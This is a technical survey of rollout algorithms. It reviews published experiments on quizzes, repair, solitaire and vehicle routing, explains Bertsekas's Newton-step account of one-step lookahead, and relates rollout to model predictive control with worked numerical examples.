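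Bertsekas and Castanon made the problem harder by allowing each question only at certain times, so that neither rule was optimal any more. They generated problems with 20 questions and 20 stages, small enough to solve exactly by dynamic programming, and averaged the results over 30 problems for each setting. In the hardest setting, only a tenth of the questions were available at a time, and the chance of a correct answer could be as low as 0.2. Rollout raised the greedy rule's reward from 41% to 75% of the optimal reward, and the index rule's from 43% to 77%. When half of the questions were available at a time, rollout raised the greedy rule from 76% to 91% and the index rule from 85% to 93%. A better base policy left less room for improvement, but rollout still closed at least half of the gap to the optimal reward in every case.

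They also tried a limited two-step lookahead, which took the four most promising first questions and examined every possible second question after each. In the hardest setting this raised the greedy result from 75% to 81%. In the easier settings it added little or nothing on average, but as much as 40 percentage points in a few difficult problems.

In a second version of the quiz, the contestant could randomly miss a turn. Evaluating the base policy by simulation would require many simulated quizzes for every candidate question. Bertsekas and Castanon replaced these simulations with a single calculation by using certainty equivalence, which fixes random quantities at typical values. For example, with 10 stages left and a 60% chance that each turn goes ahead, they evaluated the base policy as if exactly 6 turns remained.

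With this shortcut, rollout in the hardest setting raised the greedy rule's performance from 54% to 85% of the optimum and the index rule's from 56% to 86%. Bertsekas and Castanon didn't run the same test with full simulation, so the time saved and the loss in quality aren't known exactly. The loss can't have been more than about 15 percentage points, because the results were already that close to the optimum.

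*Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (Tian and Shone, 2026) tests rollout with a stronger base policy. A single repairer looks after two to eight machines in different places. The machines wear out at random, and their costs rise as they do. The base policy gives each machine an index, recalculates the indices at every step and can redirect the repairer on the way. In the 412 test problems with up to four machines, where Tian and Shone could compute the optimum, this policy cost 8.11% more than the optimum on average. Rollout reduced the average excess to 2.51% and the median excess from 4.60% to 0.66%. Over all 1,000 problems, rollout lowered the cost by an average of 3.5% to 6.3%, depending on the number of machines.

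The program had only 0.01 seconds per decision on a desktop computer, though it had already estimated the costs of frequently visited states. Tian and Shone guarded against sampling error by computing a confidence interval for each estimate and following the base policy whenever no action was clearly best. The program fell back on the base policy in 0.3% of decisions with two machines and 11.6% with eight, since a larger problem has more states and fewer simulations for each.

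### Nested rollout in solitaire

Tesauro and Galperin improved each base player only once. In *Solitaire* (2004), Yan, Diaconis and colleagues nested up to five rounds of rollout. They chose a version of Klondike solitaire in which the player can see all the cards from the start. Nothing is random after the deal, so one simulation per move is enough. They estimated that a second round in backgammon would have taken about a million times as long per move.

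The base policy scored moves by a set of rules, such as 5 points for moving a card from the table to its suit stack, and used further rules to break ties. Rollout chose a move that led to a win in simulation, or followed the base policy if no move did. For comparison, a mathematician who had studied the game for years recorded the results of 2,000 games.

| Player | Games won | 99% margin of error | Games played | Average time per game |
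|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 36.6% | ±2.8 | 2,000 | 20 minutes |
| Base policy | 13.1% | ±0.9 | 10,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 rollout | 31.2% | ±1.2 | 10,000 | 0.67 seconds |
| 2 nested rollouts | 47.6% | ±1.3 | 10,000 | 7 seconds |
| 3 nested rollouts | 56.8% | ±1.3 | 10,000 | 96 seconds |
| 4 nested rollouts | 60.5% | ±4.0 | 1,000 | 18 minutes |
| 5 nested rollouts | 70.2% | ±8.3 | 200 | 105 minutes |

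The first rollout more than doubled the number of wins, and the second was enough to beat the expert. Later gains were generally smaller, while each extra level multiplied the computing time by 6 to 13. The apparent jump at the fifth level is uncertain because it rests on only 200 games and its margin of error overlaps with the fourth level's.

Three years later, in *Searching Solitaire in Real Time*, Bjarnason, Tadepalli and Fern gained much more from a single rollout. They treated a series of draws from the deck, followed by playing a card, as one move, so each decision covered more of the game. They also used a different heuristic, which won only 16% of games alone. One rollout raised this to 61%, about the same as Yan and colleagues' four levels, and took 0.74 seconds per game. Bjarnason and colleagues had faster computers and slightly more lenient rules, so the better representation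 explains only part of the difference.

Bjarnason and colleagues also counted the games won within fixed time limits. Within 4 seconds, one level of rollout won 60% of games, two levels won 68% and four levels won 70%. Adding a second heuristic to the single level, with one for the opening and one for the end of the game, also raised its win rate to 70%. But the guarantee of improvement doesn't cover a program that switches heuristics during the game.

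### Comparisons with other planning methods

A large gain over the base policy isn't enough reason to use rollout, because rollout takes far more computation and another method might make better use of the same time. Tesauro and Galperin, for instance, found that TD-Gammon with a deeper search lost 0.00843 points per move, about twice as much as the small network with the faster truncated rollout. But they didn't say how long the deeper search took.

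*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Routing and Pickup Problem* tested rollout on simulated demand based on real taxi requests in San Francisco. In the smaller test, three taxis served a few blocks for an hour, and the base policy sent each taxi to its nearest request without coordination. At high demand, the total waiting time was 277 minutes under the base policy and 252 under rollout. It was about 270 minutes under each of two established methods, one that matched taxis to waiting passengers and one that also considered possible requests at the next stage. A planner who knew all future requests would have reached 219 minutes. The results don't include computing times for this test.

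In a larger test with 15 taxis, the matching method served as the base policy. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Routing and Pickup Problem* gives results on a relative scale, and converting them to minutes shows that rollout reduced waiting by 2% to 10%, depending on demand. This is less than the 9% to 27% reduction relative to the uncoordinated policy in the smaller test, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

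The best evidence from comparing rollout with a strong alternative comes from *Pro-Routing* (Garces and Gil, 2025), which plans routes for Harvard's evening minibuses. The base policy inserts each new request into the existing routes where it adds the least waiting time. For each request, rollout compares up to 15 sets of routes by simulating the base policy for the next hour under 20 forecasts of future requests. *Pro-Routing* compares rollout with the system in use at Harvard, several greedy rules and versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible decisions and concentrates its simulations on promising branches.

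With three minibuses, as in the real service, rollout served about 6% more requests than the closest competitor over 20 test days. The median wait was about 2 minutes, compared with 3 to 10 minutes for the other methods. Rollout took less than 20 seconds per request and was about eight times faster than the other methods that considered future requests, so extra computing time can't explain its advantage over them.

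The gain over the base policy is harder to judge. In a separate test with three minibuses over the same 20 days, the base policy rejected 20 requests and rollout rejected 10. At the average of 177 requests a day, the difference is 0.3% of all requests. This is hard to reconcile with a 6% lead over every competitor if the competitors included the same base policy. With two minibuses, rollout reduced rejections from 363 to 260. With four or more, neither policy rejected any requests.

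*Rollout-Based Approximate Dynamic Programming for MDPs with Information-Theoretic Constraints* (He, Charalambous and Stavrou, 2025) also compares rollout with another method at similar computing time. The controller has to keep a cost below a limit at every stage while using as little information about the system's state as possible. In the paper's example, the state and the control are each 0 or 1, and the cost is 1 whenever they differ. The controller plans with probabilities rather than known states, so there are infinitely many possible situations. The group's earlier method approximated them with a grid and computed a policy for all 100 stages in advance.

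The new method computes a base policy for only 5 stages in advance and improves it by rollout while the system runs. This cuts the advance computation to about a twentieth but increases the computation at each stage. With the same grid, He and colleagues found that rollout had a lower cost and needed less memory for a comparable computing time. They show the cost reduction in a graph without a percentage, and the example is very small.

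In most of these studies, the researchers who developed the rollout method also chose the problems and set up the competing methods. Failures are probably less likely to be published than successes. One of the few reported failures was on the workshop repair problem, where plain rollout did slightly worse than one of its base heuristics.

### Dependence on the simulator

Rollout can only be as good as its predictions of what will happen. In solitaire, the rules determine the result of every move. In the quiz and maintenance problems, the researchers tested the policies in the same random model that rollout used for planning, so the model couldn't be wrong. Garces and Gil set a harder test by training their forecasts on 224 days of requests and testing the policies on real requests from other days. But they still simulated the buses, with travel times based on speed limits.

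Even in backgammon, where the rules and dice probabilities are known, the simulation relies on the assumption that both sides will play like the base player. Galperin pointed out that this makes improvement hard to prove. If the base player systematically overlooks an important strategy, the simulated opponents will never use it, and rollout could choose moves that lose to it. In practice, however, he had seen only improvements.

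As well as the simple base policy, the taxi study used a neural network that had learned to imitate rollout at low demand. When demand was much higher than in training, the network alone led to 290 minutes of waiting, compared with 270 for the simple policy. Rollout reduced waiting to 247 minutes with the network as its base and 242 with the simple policy.

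## Why can a single step of lookahead gain so much?

Basic rollout optimises only the next control, yet it removed the base policy's entire excess cost in the engine problem and at least half of the shortfall in the quiz. The improvement proof doesn't explain gains this large. Bertsekas (2022) argues in *Newton’s method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control* that they are possible because one-step lookahead with any terminal cost J̃ is a step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation, and Newton's method is unusually fast.

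### Newton's method

Newton's method solves an equation h(y) = 0 by repeatedly approximating the graph of h with a straight line. Each step draws the tangent to the graph at the current guess and takes the point where the tangent crosses zero as the next guess. For h(y) = y² − 5, which is zero at √5 ≈ 2.236068, a first guess of 2 leads to 2.25, then 2.236111, and then a value correct to nine decimal places.

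The errors of these guesses are about 0.24, 0.014, 0.00004 and 0.0000000004. Each is roughly proportional to the square of the one before, which is called quadratic convergence. Value iteration normally converges only linearly, so each round multiplies the error by about the same factor. Convergence is superlinear if this factor shrinks towards zero, as it does in Newton's method.

For an equation of the form K = F(K), one draws the tangent to F at the current guess K̃ and finds where it meets the diagonal, the line on which both coordinates are equal.

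### Policies as straight lines

In the scalar system x' = 2x + u with stage cost x² + u², suppose that the cost from the next state onwards is K times that state squared. If the present control is u = Lx, the total cost is x² times

F_L(K) = 1 + L² + (2+L)²K

For a fixed L, this is a straight line in K. It meets the diagonal at K = (1+L²)/(1−(2+L)²), the cost of using u = Lx forever.

The right-hand side of the Bellman equation uses the best control for each K, so F(K) is the minimum of F_L(K) over all L. Its graph is the lower envelope of the lines, a curve that rises more and more slowly as K increases.

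With a terminal cost K̃x², one-step lookahead picks the L whose line is lowest at K̃. This line touches the curve F at K̃ and never goes below it, so it is the tangent to F at K̃. Newton's method starting from K̃ takes the point where this tangent meets the diagonal as its next iterate, and that point is exactly the cost of the lookahead policy.

### The gain from one rollout

Let the base policy be u = −1.2x, which shrinks the state by a fifth at each step. Its cost is K = 2.44/0.36 = 6.778, 60% above the optimum of 4.236. Rollout uses this cost as K̃ and chooses

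u = −2K̃x/(1+K̃) = −1.743x

The policy formula gives a cost of 4.323 for this control, and Newton's method gives the same value. At K̃ = 6.778, F equals 4.486 and has slope 4/(1+K̃)² = 0.0661. The tangent there meets the diagonal where K = 4.486 + 0.0661(K − 6.778), so K = 4.323.

| Policy | Control | Cost K | Excess over optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2x | 6.778 | 60% |
| One rollout | −1.743x | 4.323 | 2.1% |
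| Two rollouts | −1.624x | 4.2363 | 0.006% |
| Optimal | −1.618x | 4.2361 | 0 |

For this system, a little algebra gives the exact error after one step:

K_new − K* = 4(K̃−K*)² / [(1+K*)(K̃−1)(K̃+3)]

Convergence is fast near K* because the numerator contains the square of the old error. Far above K*, the denominator grows just as quickly as the numerator, so the new error never exceeds 0.764. Rollout from any stable linear policy therefore has a cost coefficient K below 5, which is 18% above the optimum. For the low-gain policy u = −1.1x, for instance, rollout reduces K from 11.6 to 4.50. Bertsekas attributes this insensitivity to the starting policy to the flatness of F above K*, where the tangent is nearly horizontal and so meets the diagonal at almost the same place wherever one draws it.

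### Savings at every later step

With many states, J̃ has one value per state and the lines become planes, but the argument is the same. Write TJ for the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as a function of J, and let P be the table of transition probabilities under the lookahead policy μ̃. In a discounted problem with finitely many states, the Newton step is

Jμ̃ = J̃ − (I − αP)⁻¹(J̃ − TJ̃)

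Gargiani, Zanelli and colleagues (2022) use this form to compare policy iteration with value iteration in *Dynamic Programming Through the Lens of Semismooth Newton-Type Methods (Extended Version)*. If J̃ is the cost of a base policy, J̃ − TJ̃ is the saving from deviating from that policy once. Value iteration subtracts only this saving from J̃. The inverse matrix equals I + αP + α²P² + …, so the Newton step also subtracts the discounted savings at all the states that the new policy will visit later.

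A single step of lookahead can gain much more than a single better decision, because the decision-maker repeats that step in every state. If a manager who always keeps the engine replaces it just once, this saves 0.609 at high mileage and nothing at low mileage. The new policy makes the same saving every time the mileage becomes high. These savings add up to 2.310 starting from high mileage and 1.890 starting from low mileage, which reduces the costs from 8 and 6.545 to the optimal 5.690 and 4.655.

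Calculating a Newton step requires solving a system of linear equations, one for each state. A decision-maker who uses lookahead on-line never has to solve them, because following the new policy is enough to get its performance, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

Policy iteration repeats the Newton step over all states, so we can judge how powerful each step is by how few rounds it needs. Rawat solved an economic growth model with 1,000 states and a discount factor of 0.96. Value iteration took 567 rounds, while policy iteration took 11.

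### Longer lookahead

The last ℓ−1 steps of an ℓ-step lookahead, starting from J̃ and working backwards, are ℓ−1 rounds of value iteration, which turn J̃ into a better estimate. The first step then chooses the control by one-step lookahead from that estimate, which amounts to one Newton step.

In the scalar example with K̃ = 6.778, two-step lookahead first moves the starting point to F(6.778) = 4.486, which is 5.9% above K*. The Newton step from there gives a policy with an excess cost of 0.04%. With three-step lookahead, the starting point is 0.8% above K* and the excess cost is 0.0009%.

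Two rollouts did better than two-step lookahead here, with an excess of 0.006%, because they make two Newton steps instead of a value iteration and a Newton step. Bertsekas considers two Newton steps much more powerful in general, if the starting point is good enough for the first step to produce a stable policy. But the second Newton step requires simulating a policy that itself uses lookahead.

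In the same picture, each simulated step of the base policy in truncated rollout is a value iteration along that policy's straight line, so it moves the starting point towards the base policy's cost, while each optimised step moves it towards J*.

### The special role of the first step

Bertsekas concludes that the first step of lookahead needs to be computed precisely, but later steps can be rougher. Errors in the later steps only shift the starting point of the Newton step, which corrects most of them. Nothing corrects a first-step error before it takes effect, because it changes the control being applied.

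In the scalar example, when the starting point is 10% above or below K*, the lookahead policy's cost is between 0.1% and 0.2% above the optimum. If the starting point is exact but the applied control is 10% too strong or too weak, the cost is between 3% and 5% above the optimum.

*Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) supports this with a related result for a controller that simulates a learned policy and then improves the resulting plan by one Newton step. This step solves the optimality conditions of the finite plan, not the Bellman equation. With exact derivatives, the remaining suboptimality is proportional to the square of the learned policy's error. With a common approximation that requires less computation, the reduction in suboptimality is linear at best, although the paper notes that the correction is often accurate enough in practice.

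Bertsekas also warns against ruling out first moves early, as Monte Carlo tree search often does. However, Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon program stopped simulating some moves early and still played much better than its base players. Precision in the first step therefore doesn't require equal computation for every first move.

### Certainty equivalence after the first step

This advice is mainly useful in problems with random disturbances. With three controls and ten possible disturbances at each step, a full five-step lookahead has 30^5, or about 24 million, possible futures. Certainty equivalence fixes every disturbance at one value, which leaves only 3^5 = 243. But fixing the first disturbance means that the first controls are no longer compared as they are in the Bellman equation, and much of the benefit of the Newton step is lost.

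Planning for average demand can lead to a bad decision, as in the case of a warehouse that sells perishable goods. Demand next week will be either 0 or 10 units, with equal probability. Each unit of unmet demand costs 3 and each unsold unit costs 1. A manager who assumes demand will equal its average of 5 orders 5 units and expects no cost. The actual cost is 5 if demand is 0 and 15 if demand is 10, which averages 10. Ordering 10 units would cost 5 on average.

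The remedy is to keep the first disturbance random and fix only the later ones. In the example with three controls, this leaves 30 × 3^4 = 2,430 futures, ten times as many as under full certainty equivalence but one ten-thousandth of the full number. The fixed values now affect only the starting point of the Newton step, which can still be poor if those values are badly wrong.

Bertsekas says that his work with Castanon on the quiz problem was the first to test this method, and he judges that the loss in performance is often small. The quiz results are consistent with that judgment but can't establish it, because they include no comparison with full simulation.

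### Poor starting points

Fast convergence is assured only when J̃ is close to the optimal cost function. In the scalar example, setting K̃ = 0.5 makes J̃ greatly underestimate future costs. One-step lookahead then gives u = −0.667x, which is too weak to stabilize the system, so the state grows by a third at every step and the cost is infinite. The tangent at K̃ is steeper than the diagonal and meets it at K = −1.857, which can't be the cost of any policy. Two-step lookahead uses the tangent at F(0.5) = 2.333 instead, and its policy, u = −1.4x, has a cost of 4.625, only 9% above the optimum.

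According to Bertsekas, when predictive control performs poorly even though its model is right, the reason is usually that J̃ lies outside the region where the Newton step converges. He suggests either a better approximation, such as a larger neural network, or more steps of lookahead and simulation. Exact rollout from a stable policy avoids the problem, because its J̃ is never below J* and the rollout policy is always stable.

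Staying stable doesn't guarantee a large gain, though. Gargiani and colleagues note that when policy iteration is far from the solution of a discounted problem, its general guarantee is much like that of value iteration. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most α, so for α = 0.99 the guaranteed reduction is only 1%. Rawat cites work by John Fearnley, who constructed problems in which policy iteration needs exponentially many rounds.

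*A Globally Convergent Line-Search Quasi-Newton Method for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also has separate local and global results. Its algorithm approximates Newton's method and converges from any starting point. The paper proves superlinear convergence near the solution but only linear convergence in general.

### Ties between controls

The classical form of Newton's method also requires a smooth curve, but the Bellman equation of a problem with finitely many controls has kinks. In the engine problem, keeping a high-mileage engine costs 0.8 + 0.9J(high) and replacing it costs 1.5 + 0.9J(low). The kink occurs where these costs are equal, which is when J(high) exceeds J(low) by 0.778. There are two candidate tangents at that point, one for each control.

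The equation is linear between kinks, so the Newton step solves it exactly if J̃ lies on the same linear piece as the solution. Any J̃ that is between 0.778 and 3.333 higher at high mileage than at low mileage leads to the optimal policy, even J̃ = 100 at low mileage and 101 at high. J̃ = 0 lies on the wrong piece, so the manager never replaces the engine. Two-step lookahead succeeded narrowly because one value iteration raises the difference from 0 to 0.8, just above the 0.778 threshold.

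Mathematicians have extended Newton's method to equations with kinks. Bertsekas proves quadratic convergence near the solution for problems with finitely many states and controls, assuming the relevant linear equations have unique solutions. Gargiani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for finite discounted problems with a different proof. Their proof excludes policies that are best only at isolated ties, although they argue that other methods can replace this assumption. They also find that the method can work in a much larger region than the one in Bertsekas's proof.

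For finite problems, however, these theorems are less informative than they seem. Once J̃ is close enough to J*, lookahead selects only optimal controls, so the next step is exact. The theorems don't establish how close J̃ has to be, or how much one step gains when the base policy is far from optimal.

### Two-player games

In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain, so the Bellman equation contains a minimum over one player's moves and a maximum over the other's. Its graph need not be the lower envelope of straight lines. Rawat counts these games among the problems with the Newton structure, but Bertsekas warns that policy iteration may oscillate in them, as Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak showed in 1969.

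A small game shows how. In each round, the decision-maker either pays 1 and goes on to the next round, or lets an opponent choose. The opponent can end the game, which costs the decision-maker 5, or go on to the next round at no charge. With α = 0.9, the equation is

J = min{ 1 + 0.9J, max{ 5, 0.9J } }

The solution is J = 5, where the decision-maker leaves the choice to the opponent, who ends the game. But if the estimate J̃ is 0, paying 1 looks cheaper than losing 5. Paying 1 in every round costs 10 in total, so the next estimate is 10. Leaving the choice to the opponent now looks cheaper, at 9 compared with 10, because the opponent seems to prefer going on. If both players kept to these choices, the cost would be 0, so the estimate returns to 0 and the cycle repeats.

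Value iteration starting from zero reaches the correct answer in seven rounds. Policy iteration also reaches it if one computes the opponent's best reply to each new policy, but this means solving the opponent's whole problem in every round.

The difficulty matters because AlphaZero and the backgammon programs are Bertsekas's leading examples. Bertsekas acknowledges that AlphaZero would fit his framework more closely if it faced a fixed opponent whose moves it could predict. Against such an opponent, the game becomes a decision problem for one player.

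### Proofs, pictures and experience

The link between policy iteration and Newton's method is much older than Bertsekas's paper. *From Convex Optimization to MDPs* (2021) traces it to work by Kalaba in 1959. David Kleinman proved in 1968 that policy iteration converges quadratically for linear systems with quadratic costs. Bertsekas extended the Newton interpretation from the cost functions of policies to any J̃, and to longer lookahead and truncated rollout.

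For more general problems, Bertsekas relies partly on diagrams and practical experience. He calls the superlinear relation between the error in J̃ and the lookahead policy's excess cost "a plausible result, which likely holds under appropriate conditions". He also says that several of his suggested results still need rigorous proof, including the claim that simulating a base policy can substitute for optimising over more steps while using less computation.

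In an independent analysis, *Warm-Start Actor-Critic*, Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023) study programs that start from a policy trained in advance and keep improving it with approximate evaluations and updates. They treat each update as a Newton step with an added error. If the errors are biased, meaning that they don't average out to zero, the policy's shortfall stays above a positive lower bound even when the initial policy is good. The result for exact lookahead still holds, but this limits what one can infer from it about systems that learn their updates.

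Bertsekas also uses Newton's method to explain why AlphaZero plays much better with lookahead than its trained network does alone. He calls the Newton step the major determinant of the on-line policy's quality. Yet he also reports the common belief that long lookahead is the main reason such chess programs succeed. In his framework, every step of lookahead after the first is a value iteration that prepares for the Newton step. If the common belief is right, much of the improvement comes from these value iterations.

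Newton's method implies that, close to the optimum, rollout should leave a smaller share of the excess cost as the base policy improves. In the scalar example, the first rollout leaves 3.4% of the excess and the second leaves 0.3% of what remained. The backgammon results roughly follow this pattern, since rollout reduced the losses of stronger base players by larger factors. The quiz with half of the questions available does not follow it. Rollout left about 38% of the greedy rule's shortfall but 47% of the shortfall of the index rule, which is the better base policy. Neither rule was within 10% of the optimum, so they may have been too far away for the prediction to apply.

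## In what sense is model predictive control a form of rollout?

One of the oldest forms of model predictive control (MPC) chooses exactly the same controls as a rollout algorithm, and several later forms include rollout. The general methods differ in that rollout evaluates each control by simulating an existing policy, whereas MPC optimises a short plan and may not involve an existing policy.

### The MPC cycle

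*Reducing the Prediction Horizon in NMPC* (2011), where the N stands for nonlinear, describes MPC as a way of approximately solving infinite-horizon problems that are in general computationally intractable. At each sampling time, which might come once a minute in a refinery, the controller

1. measures or estimates the current state x₀;
2. finds the ℓ controls u₀, …, u_(ℓ−1) that minimise g(x₀,u₀) + … + g(x_(ℓ−1),u_(ℓ−1)) + J̃(x_ℓ), using the model x_(k+1) = f(x_k,u_k) to predict the states and keeping every state and control within its limits;
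3. applies u₀;
4. discards the other controls and starts again from step 1 at the next sampling time.

The limits in step 2 are a large part of MPC's appeal to industry. A valve can only open so far, and a reactor must stay below a certain temperature. The optimisation takes such limits into account directly, so the designer doesn't have to build them into a formula for the control.

The plan covers only ℓ steps, but the system keeps running, so the designer has to account for what happens afterwards. A terminal cost J̃(x_ℓ) penalizes plans that end in a bad state. A terminal constraint allows only plans that end in a given set of states. In the original MPC schemes, this set contained only the target state, usually zero.

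### Why feasibility must persist

With limits, the optimisation may have a solution in one cycle and none in the next, which leaves the controller with nothing to apply. Basic rollout doesn't have this difficulty.

Suppose that in the earlier scalar system, x' = 2x + u, the control must stay between −1 and 1 and the state between −2 and 2. A controller with a one-step window and no terminal constraint starts at x = 1.2. It finds a permitted control, because u = −1 leads to 1.4. In the next cycle, u = −1 leads to 1.8, but from there even u = −1 leads to 2.6, which is outside the limit. This violation was already unavoidable at 1.2, since no permitted control can reduce a state of 1 or more, but a one-step optimisation couldn't detect it.

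A terminal constraint prevents such failures. Suppose the window has ℓ steps and every plan must end at zero. After the controller applies u₀, the remaining ℓ−1 controls still lead from the new state to zero, and a final control of zero keeps the system there. These ℓ controls form a permitted plan for the next cycle. So if the optimisation has a solution once, it has one in every later cycle, as long as the model is correct. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

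The drawback is that the controller can handle fewer starting states. The limited control can bring the state to zero in two steps only if it starts within 0.75 of zero, and in three steps only if it starts within 0.875. A larger terminal set allows more starting states. The policy u = −1.2x respects the control limit whenever the state is within 0.833 of zero, and it shrinks the state by a fifth at each step, so the state stays in this range. If a two-step plan only has to end in this range, with u = −1.2x as the continuation, the controller can start from anywhere within 0.958 of zero.

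In systems with many state variables, finding such sets can take a lot of computation. Bertsekas notes that designers ordinarily compute them off-line. A simpler option is to replace the limits on the state with penalties in the stage cost. The optimisation then nearly always has a solution, but the solution may break a limit.

### The terminal constraint as a base heuristic

The identity between the two methods holds for MPC that requires x_ℓ = 0. For any given first control u₀, the best remaining controls are those that take the next state to zero in ℓ−1 steps at the lowest cost. Let H(x) be the cost of the best such plan from state x, with H(x) infinite if there is none. The first control that MPC applies is then the one that attains

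min over u of { g(x,u) + H(f(x,u)) }

This is one-step rollout with a base heuristic that drives the state to zero in ℓ−1 steps at the lowest cost and then keeps it there. Bertsekas pointed this out in his 2005 survey *Dynamic Programming and Suboptimal Control*. An MPC solver optimises all ℓ controls together instead of trying each possible first control and running the heuristic after it. But if it finds the true minimum, it applies the same control as the rollout algorithm.

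*Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* describes the same controller in another way, as rollout with ℓ optimised steps and the base policy "stay at zero". The cost of this policy is known only at zero, so every plan must end there.

In the scalar system without limits, let the window be two steps long. The base heuristic then has one step to reach zero, so it must apply u = −2x, and its cost is 5x². Two-step MPC therefore minimises

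x² + u² + 5(2x + u)²

which gives u = −1.667x. This policy reduces the state to a third of its size at each step and has K = 4.25, only 0.3% above the optimum of 4.236. The base heuristic's cost is 18% above it.

Starting from x = 6, the base heuristic applies −12, for a total cost of 36 + 144 = 180. The MPC controller plans to apply −10, which leads to 2, and then −4, which leads to zero, for a total cost of 156. It applies only the first of these controls. When it plans again from 2, it no longer has to reach zero in a single step, so it chooses −3.333 instead of −4. This happens in every cycle, so the state never quite reaches zero, although every plan ends there. The total cost is 153, compared with 152.5 for the optimal policy.

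### One inequality for improvement and stability

Rollout researchers have mostly wanted to show that their policy costs no more than the base policy. MPC researchers have mostly wanted to show that their controller is stable. For the controller with a zero terminal constraint, both results follow from

H(x) ≥ min over u of { g(x,u) + H(f(x,u)) }

This is the sequential improvement condition for rollout. It holds here because staying at zero adds no cost. After the first step of the heuristic's plan, one option is to follow the rest of the plan and stay at zero for the extra step, so restarting the heuristic can lower the cost but never raise it.

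The heuristic isn't sequentially consistent if it has two or more steps, because restarting it can change the plan. From x = 6, a two-step heuristic plans −10 and then −4. If it restarts at x = 2 after the first step, it again has two steps and plans −3.333 and then −1.333, which lowers the remaining cost from 20 to 17.33. The weaker condition is enough for the proof.

Let V(x) be the right-hand side of the inequality, which is the cost of the plan that MPC finds from x. The inequality says that V(x) is at most H(x) in every state. If the controller applies u in state x and moves to x', then

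V(x) = g(x,u) + H(x') ≥ g(x,u) + V(x')

The planned cost thus falls by at least the stage cost in every cycle. In the first cycle of the example, the stage cost is 136 and the planned cost falls by 138.67, from 156 to 17.33. Over all cycles, the stage costs total at most V(x₀), which is at most H(x₀). So MPC costs no more than the base heuristic, which is the rollout result. The total is also finite, which makes the policy stable in the sense used here. If every state other than zero has a positive cost, as with x² + u², the state must approach zero.

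Control engineers call V a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its target. Bertsekas notes that a general terminal cost J̃ also gives a stable policy if the inequality holds with J̃ in place of H. In the scalar system, the inequality holds for a terminal cost K̃x² whenever K̃ is at least 4.236.

### Stopping the solver early

The argument relied on the solver finding the best plan in every cycle. Often it can't, because the next control is due before the calculation has finished. Pierre Scokaert, David Mayne and James Rawlings showed in 1999 that a plan is enough for stability, even if it isn't the best one, when it satisfies the constraints and keeps the cost function low enough. The controller can get such a plan from the previous cycle with little extra computation.

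Suppose the last plan had a total cost of V and the controller has applied its first control, at a stage cost of g. The controller removes this control from the plan, moves the others forward by one step and adds a zero control at the end. The shifted plan satisfies all the constraints and costs V − g. If the solver starts from it and accepts only changes that lower the cost, it can stop at any time and still return a plan that costs at most V − g. This bound is enough to prove stability, and it means the controller's total cost can't exceed that of the first plan.

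In the example, the controller reaches x = 2 with the shifted plan of applying −4 and then nothing, at a cost of 20. With enough time, the solver lowers this to 17.33. If it has to stop halfway, it might return −3.6 followed by −0.8, which costs 17.76. With no time, the controller applies −4, and the total cost from x = 6 is 156 instead of 153.

The shifted plan acts as a base policy. It is a complete course of action with a known cost, which the new optimisation only has to match or beat. Fortified rollout uses its stored plan in the same way. In both cases the control depends on the stored plan as well as the current state, so the resulting rule isn't strictly a policy.

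However, the shifted plan is certain to be feasible only if the system moves exactly as predicted. If a disturbance takes the state to 2.3 instead of 2, the control −4 leads to 0.6, and the plan misses its target. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, in *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC*, proved that controllers which don't find the global minimum can still be exponentially stable, meaning that the state's distance from its target shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence. This stability holds under any sufficiently small disturbances and measurement errors, although problems with hard limits on the state need an extra continuity assumption. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) point out in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* that some forms of MPC have no guaranteed robustness to disturbances.

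A solver that stops early may also return a plan that slightly violates the constraints. *Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013) handles this for linear systems with an algorithm that estimates how far its answer is from satisfying the constraints. The controller then gives the solver stricter limits than the real ones. For example, if the solver can overshoot by at most 0.05, a real limit of 1 becomes 0.95. The resulting controller keeps within the real limits and is asymptotically stable, so the state approaches its target.

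### MPC with a base policy inside it

A zero terminal constraint is very restrictive, and it is unnecessary if a stabilising policy is already known. From 1998 onwards, Giuseppe De Nicolao, Lalo Magni and Riccardo Scattolini proposed controllers that optimise the first ℓ controls and use the total cost of following the known policy from then on as the terminal cost. In the terms used here, this is rollout with the known policy as the base policy, ℓ optimised steps and no truncation. Bertsekas notes that the resulting policy is stable for every ℓ if the base policy is stable. The designer must be able to calculate or simulate the base policy's cost from every state where a plan might end.

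The method in *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* needs this cost only at states the system has already visited. It builds on learning MPC, which Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli developed for tasks that a machine repeats from the same starting state, such as laps of a race track. After each run, the controller records every state x the system visited and the cost Jμ(x) of the rest of the run. In the next run, every plan must end in a recorded state, and that state's recorded cost is the terminal cost. From that state, the controller could repeat what it did before, so the recorded run takes the place of a base policy.

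Rosolia and Borrelli worked with continuous states and controls, whereas *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* allows states and controls of any kind. But if the controls are continuous and there are m recorded states, the controller has to solve up to m optimisation problems in every cycle, one for each possible end point.

One of the paper's tests uses a system with two state variables. At each step the system shrinks the state by 20% and rotates it by 60 degrees, in a direction that depends on the sign of the first variable. The base policy applies no control.

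| Starting state | No control | Rollout, 5 steps | Classical MPC, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5.56 | 5.02 | 7.28 |
| (8, −9) | 402.8 | 318.9 | 355.8 |

Rollout lowered the cost by 10% from the first state and 21% from the second. Classical MPC had a window twice as long but did worse than rollout in both cases, and from (1, 1) it did worse than no control. Nothing in its design tied its cost to the base policy's. Two starting states are far too few to rank the methods, but they show that a longer window can't always replace a good terminal cost.

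A second test limits the sum of the squared controls over a whole run to 0.5, as if the system ran on a small battery. Standard MPC theory doesn't cover this kind of limit. The paper handles it by making the remaining energy part of the state. The recorded run had a cost of 74.7 and used 0.19 units of energy. Rollout with four optimised steps reduced the cost to 59.5 and used exactly 0.5 units. Without the limit, it would have reduced the cost to 49.9 and used 1.86 units.

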